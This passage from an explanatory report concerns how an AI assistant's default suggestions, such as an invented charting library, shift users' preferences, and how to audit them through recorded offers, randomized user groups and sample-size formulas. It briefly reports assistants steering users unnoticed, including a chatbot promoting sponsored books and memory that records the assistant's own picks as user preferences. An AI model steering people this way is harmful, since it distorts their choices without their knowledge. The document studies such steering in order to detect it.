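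A different problem is that an assistant may store a guess as a user's preference. If a user accepts Alder without comment, the assistant can accurately note that she "uses Alder", but "prefers Alder" would be a guess. A mistaken note matters more now that OpenAI relies less on detailed style rules, because there are fewer general rules to counteract it.

### Limiting how far a default may shift preferences

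Kanwal and Tran propose governing an AI system's effect on preferences directly. In their view, developers should measure how people's preferences change as they use a system, decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and keep the change within bounds. The simplest way to put this into practice would be to limit the induced preference P:

|A1 − A0| ≤ m

A provider that set m at 5 percentage points would have to reconsider Alder, which gained 8 points from being the default.

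It is hard to choose whose preferences should set A0, the baseline. In the search model, the share of Chrome users who would pick Bing rises 15 points after they try it. If the baseline is people who haven't tried Bing, a 5-point limit would rule out a trial that mostly corrected a mistake. That baseline also isn't neutral, because years with Google as the default helped produce it.

If researchers compare users' answers with those they gave a year earlier, some of the difference would have appeared without the assistant, because preferences change with age, circumstances and experience, as Kanwal and Tran stress. If they instead compare users with people who have never had an assistant, they would count everything users learned from theirs as a distortion.

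The best baseline is probably a group of people who have spent equal time with each of the main options, in random order. If users' preferences shift toward the default more than this group's do, the extra shift is more likely to come from the default itself, or from the assistant's arguments for it, than from finding out what the option is like. Such a group is expensive to run, so a provider could keep it for high-stakes defaults. A shift too far beyond this baseline should lead to a review, not an automatic ban, since the users may have learned something useful that the baseline group missed.

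The limit should also depend on what is changing. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants and practical goals from people's identities and values. A 15-point shift in people's preferred charting library may be harmless, but a 5-point shift in whether they would rather confide in an AI than a friend deserves attention.

### A sample rule

The following rule covers one decision, which charting library to offer first in the invented case. It assumes that Alder got 28 percent of the comparison group's picks from the open list, more than any other library.

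| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The user wants a chart, and neither the request nor the project specifies a library. |
| Option | Use Alder. Say so in one sentence and name one alternative. |
| Reason | In a test with 1,000 users and a randomly ordered list, more people picked Alder than any other library. The company earns nothing from the choice. |
| When to ask | Ask before a second file comes to depend on Alder, or at the start if the user says the project will last or that other people will work on it. |
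| If the user can't decide | Keep Alder and don't ask again in this project. |
| What to store | Record "the assistant chose Alder" with this project only. Record "prefers Alder" only if the user says so or picks it from a list with nothing preselected. |
| Review | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the default model changes or Alder develops a security problem. |

Alder is the most popular library, but only 28 percent of users would pick it. It is still a reasonable default for a single chart because a user who wants a different library can get it with one short message. When correcting the default takes no longer than answering a question, asking every user first can't save time overall.

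The same 28 percent is a strong reason to ask before the code grows. Often neither the assistant nor the user can tell at the start whether a script will last, so the rule also relies on something the assistant can observe, the appearance of a second file. By then the user has seen a chart or two and has a little more basis for choosing.

If the company did earn money from Alder, the rule would need a different option. The assistant could list three suitable libraries in random order, describe each at the same length, and let the user pick.

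### Whether questions tire users

An assistant that asked about every detail would tire its users, but a reminder that people can ignore may achieve little. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's retirement plan and were mailed a survey asking, among other things, when they intended to join. Of the 123 who replied, 3.3 percent enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't reply. An assistant should therefore save its questions for choices where it needs an answer, and then wait for one.

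Some evidence suggests that extra effort at the right moment improves decisions. In a classroom experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students AI suggestions for revising their own writing, half of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write down their reasons accepted 41 percent, and they were no less likely to accept the good ones. The comparison covers only 129 students doing one exercise, and many of their written reasons were superficial. It also doesn't show how students would feel about writing reasons every day.

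The provider can make a question less tiring by having the assistant ask it once per project or suggest an answer. Some employers sent staff who hadn't joined the pension plan a postcard with a savings rate and investments already filled in, so they only had to sign it and mail it back. Carroll and colleagues report that this and a similar online form raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. An assistant could similarly say that it plans to use Alder and ask whether that is all right. It shouldn't record a yes in memory as a preference, though, because it suggested the answer.

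### Whether any order is neutral

Whether an assistant offers options in a list or in a question, it has to name one first. Shuffling the order gives each library or shop the same advantage across many users, though each user still sees one of them first. Shuffling also lets the provider measure how much position matters, by comparing how often people pick an option when it comes first with how often they pick it when it comes last.

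Treating all options equally doesn't always serve users. If one of three libraries has a known security flaw, shuffling would put it at the top for a third of users. The assistant should leave that library out, or put it last and explain why.

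## Auditing what an assistant offers first

Under the sample rule for charts, the assistant should use the Alder library, say so, and ask before a second file depends on it. An audit checks whether the assistant follows the rule and what happens to the people who get Alder. The auditor records what the assistant offers, runs an experiment to see how the offer affects users, and then removes the default to see what they choose. Recording comes first because it takes days and needs no users, while the experiment can take months. If the assistant names a different library every other time, the experiment has no single default to test.

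### Recording the offers

The auditor sends the assistant a request that leaves the choice open, such as "draw a chart from this spreadsheet", and repeats it while varying anything that might change the answer. Five wordings, four user profiles, three memory states and two model versions make 120 combinations, and running each one 20 times makes 2,400 runs. Sending a single wording 2,400 times would precisely measure how the assistant responds to that wording, but would reveal little about its choices under other conditions.

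The three memory states could be an empty memory, a note that the assistant chose Alder last time, and a note that the user prefers Alder. If both notes raise Alder's share by the same amount, the assistant is treating its own past choices as the user's preferences.

The report on this stage should name the most common offer, give its share of the runs, and show how concentrated the offers are. One simple measure of concentration is the effective number of options:

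N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is one option's share of the runs. If three libraries get 70, 20 and 10 percent, N is about 1.9. If they get a third each, N is 3. Estimating the shares precisely takes many runs. An option that comes up in 7 of 10 runs could have a true share of about 40 to 89 percent, but 140 of 200 runs narrows that range to between 63 and 76 percent.

The auditor should also save everything the assistant showed, including the options it didn't recommend. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that an assistant can rank the best option correctly and still cause a harmful switch by displaying an alternative beside it.

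### A model for this stage

The best-developed example is ACES, the simulated online shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. In each run, an AI agent saw a page of eight products of one kind, such as mouse pads or toothpaste, and had to buy one. The researchers told the agent that the shopper had no requirements and to use its best judgment, so each purchase shows what the agent offers first.

Between runs, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly reassigned the "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" labels. Since positions were random, a product that sold better in the top row must have done so because of the row.

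The researchers used a standard choice model to estimate a number b for each feature, which shows how strongly that feature affects the odds of a purchase. If a product's share is p, adding the feature changes it to:

p′ = p × eᵇ / (1 − p + p × eᵇ)

For GPT-4.1, the coefficient b for the "Overall Pick" label was 0.802, so a product that the agent had picked 10 percent of the time rose to 19.9 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other changes, with the price and row figures derived from the published estimates.

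| Change to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Moves from second row to first | 27% | 24% | 14% |

The agents reacted sensibly to price and ratings, but for two of the three, moving up one row mattered about as much as doubling the price. Telling the agents to ignore position had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the position effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position still mattered when the agents saw a plain text list instead of a web page, so an auditor can't eliminate the effect by removing the layout.

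Sellers can change the offers too. The researchers had a second AI rewrite one product's title, using only its real features. About three-quarters of these rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mouse pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. An auditor who finds that an agent has started choosing a different product should therefore check whether the seller's page has changed before blaming the provider.

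### What changed between model versions

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers reran part of the experiment with the same products. The best-selling brands of office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one Fitbit's share fell by about 25 percentage points. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of being chosen by about 7 percent in the Preview version but raised them by about 80 percent in its replacement.

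A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Between early August and late September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash came to favor the top row more strongly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed. So the auditor should record the date of every run as well as the model's name.

All of these models are old, and their numbers are no guide to a current assistant. Reasoning settings also seem to matter. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason less. An audit run only at the highest setting could miss a bias that affects everyone on a cheaper plan that uses a lower one.

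Averaging across models can hide a bias too. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), moving a hotel down from first place lowered its chance of a recommendation by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The order hardly affected most of the models' recommendations, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of first place was about 26 points.

An auditor who doesn't shuffle the options can mistake the effect of position for a preference. The AI shoppers in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose whichever option came first in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when they had little other basis for choosing. An AI model used to judge the offers can have the same problem. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* notes that AI judges are biased by position and length, and toward their own output. An auditor can fairly safely use a model to extract library names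 from 2,400 replies, but not to decide which library was best for the user.

### Measuring the effect on users

Recording an assistant's offers doesn't show what people do with them. To find that out, the auditor has to vary the offers at random for real users.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) audited search engines, without the companies' help, to measure how much the order of results affects what people click. That question was central to the case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service. Over five months, 85 people used a browser extension on Google and Bing. For each new search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or made one change, such as swapping the first two results. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice.

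The extension recorded the position of each result that people clicked, but not what they had searched for. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement, so nobody saw the results change order. The researchers excluded each person's first four days of clicks, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

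Google's top result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place, 24 percent when the extension moved it to second, and about 16 percent in third. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's own top result got more clicks there than its replacements did. People were responding both to the order and to how useful the results were.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical of people who use search engines. But the finding is more believable because the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in Britain when a result moved down two places.

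The changes in such an experiment should be mild. An earlier Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because its changes degraded users' results too much. An auditor can reasonably swap Alder and Birch if both are good, but shouldn't make a library with a known security flaw the default.

### Why the assistant experiment needs fixed groups

The search experiment made a new random choice for each search. That works if the order of results today doesn't affect what people click tomorrow. This assumption fails for an assistant that remembers past conversations. It also fails for the choice of software library, even when the assistant has no memory, because code written yesterday is still in use. An auditor should therefore assign each person to one offer and keep it the same throughout. If colleagues share code, the whole team should get the same offer.

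For the charting library, three groups would be enough. One gets Alder, one gets Birch, and the comparison group has to choose at the start. The auditor should count how many people in each group are using each library after a week, a month, three months and six months.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a similar plan for search engines but reports no results. Some participants get no change, some must switch, some must choose, and some have their iPhone's default changed automatically. The researchers planned a second round after a delay to see whether any changes last, and in both rounds they ask people how good they think the search engines are. One group gets a list of search engines with Google at the bottom, which helps separate liking Google from picking the first name on the list.

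### How many users it takes

Suppose 20 percent of the comparison group would pick Alder from an open list, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25 percent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here p₁ is 0.25 and p₂ is 0.20, so:

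n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

If half the participants are likely to drop out, the auditor needs to recruit about 2,180 for each group, or 6,540 for all three. Smaller differences take many more participants to detect. Telling 22 percent from 20 percent would require about 6,500 people left in each group after dropout.

An audit with 1,090 people per group can still be inconclusive, because the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 3.5 points either way. If the auditor finds a rise of 3 points, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 6.5, so a provider that had promised to keep the shift below 5 points couldn't claim to have passed.

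### Taking the default away

At the end of the experiment, the assistant stops choosing a library and asks everyone to pick one from a randomly ordered list for their next project. Comparing the groups' picks gives the induced preference P.

Users still make that choice with their old files and notes around them, so the auditor should follow it with another choice in a new setting. Each participant could start a different kind of project in a fresh workspace, with no old code to copy and the assistant's memory cleared so that it doesn't bring up Alder unprompted.

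A better version would clear the assistant's memory for a random half of the participants. If Alder does well only among participants whose assistant kept its notes, the carry-over comes from the memory. If it does equally well in both halves, the carry-over probably comes from the users themselves. Participants should agree to this in advance and get their notes back afterward, since some will have spent months building them.

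The auditor should write down the analysis and the thresholds before the data come in, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The auditor can do this without telling participants what the study is about. Allcott registered the search-engine trial but kept the design out of the public entry until the trial was over, because participants might otherwise have learned its purpose.

### What an outsider can do

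Anyone with an account can do most of the recording. The auditor should use the same app as ordinary users, because a developer's direct connection to the model may leave out the app's instructions and memory system. The main difficulty is knowing which version of the model answered, since the app may not show it. Sending the same small set of requests every day would at least reveal when something had changed.

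Outsiders can also run the experiment if they can pay for participants. A browser extension can reorder a list of running shoes much as it reorders search results. It works less well on a paragraph arguing for one pair, because someone would have to rewrite the argument. The auditor can avoid this problem by building a separate chat page on the same model, as Salvi and colleagues did for their book experiment, though people may behave differently there than in an app they use every day.

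Answering some questions requires the provider's records. An outsider can show that the assistant favors Alder, but usually can't tell whether the cause is training, an instruction from the company or a payment. Outsiders also can't see how often real users leave the choice of library open, how many change it later, or what the memory system stores out of view. The provider can also run the experiment far more cheaply, because it can assign thousands of existing users to different offers without recruiting anyone.

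The provider has an interest in the result, so it would be sensible for the provider to assign the groups and for an outside auditor to write the plan and analyze anonymous records of everyone assigned.

### How audits go wrong

| Error | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People who dislike the default drop out | Those who leave the Alder group differ from those who leave the others | Pay a random sample of dropouts to answer the final question |
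| Memory carries one group's offer into another | Users in the Birch group get Alder without asking for it | Start with an empty memory and check the offers in every group |
| The model changes midway | Offers or choices shift in all groups on the same day | Report the periods before and after separately |
| The auditor takes satisfaction for preference | Ratings are high, but people pick something else from an open list | Use the choice to measure preference |
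| The auditor takes a low opt-out rate for approval | People are equally unlikely to leave the opposite default | Compare both stay rates, then require a choice |

Dropout is the hardest of these to spot. Suppose 1,000 people have Alder as their default and 1,000 are in the comparison group. The default changes nobody's preference, and 200 people in each group would pick Alder at the end. In the comparison group, half of those who prefer Alder and half of the others leave, so Alder gets 100 of the remaining 500 choices, or 20 percent. In the Alder group, 120 of the 200 who prefer Alder stay, but only 380 of the other 800 do, so Alder gets 120 of 500 choices, or 24 percent.

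The audit would report an induced preference of 4 points when there was none. Both groups lost exactly half their members, so equal dropout rates do not rule out this error. Recruiting twice as many people would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Satisfaction ratings also mislead, because people may rate an assistant highly for being pleasant or saving them time, whatever they think of the option it picked. In the book experiment, people who used the chatbot were more satisfied than those who searched, but no more confident that their book was a good fit.

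### Why asking users about steering is a weak check

Auditors can't rely on asking users whether the assistant pushed them toward something, because each user sees only their own conversation. Someone whose assistant recommended Alder can't tell whether it would have recommended Birch to another person with the same spreadsheet, or whether it has recommended Alder to everyone since the last update. A user who answers "no" may not have been steered, or may have been steered without noticing.

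The book experiment supports this, since few people detected the promotion even when the chatbot argued for particular titles. People who say they noticed bias may not have identified it correctly either. Among people in the search group who suspected bias, only 24 percent of the books they named were ones the researchers had promoted. That is barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, since a fifth of the catalog was sponsored.

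Complaints are still worth reading because they can help an auditor decide where to look. They can't show how common the steering is, and a provider shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as a good result.

### A one-page report

The form below is filled in with the invented Alder case and a few extra made-up results. The thresholds are judgment calls for a low-stakes default like this one, and a provider might want stricter ones for a default that affects people's health or money.

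| Item | Result | What would trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Charts with no library specified. Model version, settings, memory state and dates attached. | None, but the audit doesn't count without these details |
| Offers | Alder in 92% of runs before the last update and 90% after | A different library leads after an update: restore Alder until someone has tested the new one |
| Effect of order | Alder's share falls 2 points when it comes last in a list | A fall of more than 5 points: shuffle the list |
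| Stay rates after six months | Alder 70%, Birch 70% | None. A high stay rate is never a reason to keep a default |
| Active choice, comparison group | Alder 28%, Birch 24% | Another library leads by at least 5 points, and by more than the margin of error: make it the default |
| Users keeping an option they wouldn't pick (S − A1) | At least 34% of users | The time they lose is greater than the time a question would take: ask first |
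| Induced preference (P) | 8 points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 12 | The whole interval is above 5 points: outside review before the default continues |
| Dropout | 50% in each group, and a follow-up of dropouts found no difference in their choices | The dropouts' choices differ between groups: don't use P until it includes them |
| Next audit | June 1, 2027 | A new default model or a security problem: repeat the recording at once |

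Alder remains the assistant's first suggestion because it is the most popular library in the comparison group. Alder and Birch have identical stay rates, so those rates give no reason to prefer Alder to Birch.

The result for induced preference is inconclusive. The default almost certainly shifted some people toward Alder, since the interval excludes zero, but the shift could be smaller than 5 points. If the true shift is 8 points, the auditor would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that it is above 5. That may not be worth the money for a charting library, and the provider could instead give users a fair look at Birch before asking them to choose.

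In this trial, the assistant used Alder without ever asking, and 34 percent of users kept a library they wouldn't pick. That share is high enough to justify a change. If each of those users loses an hour to the wrong library, the average loss across all users is about 20 minutes, while a question takes 10 seconds. The next audit should check whether asking the question that the sample rule requires lowers the 34 percent.
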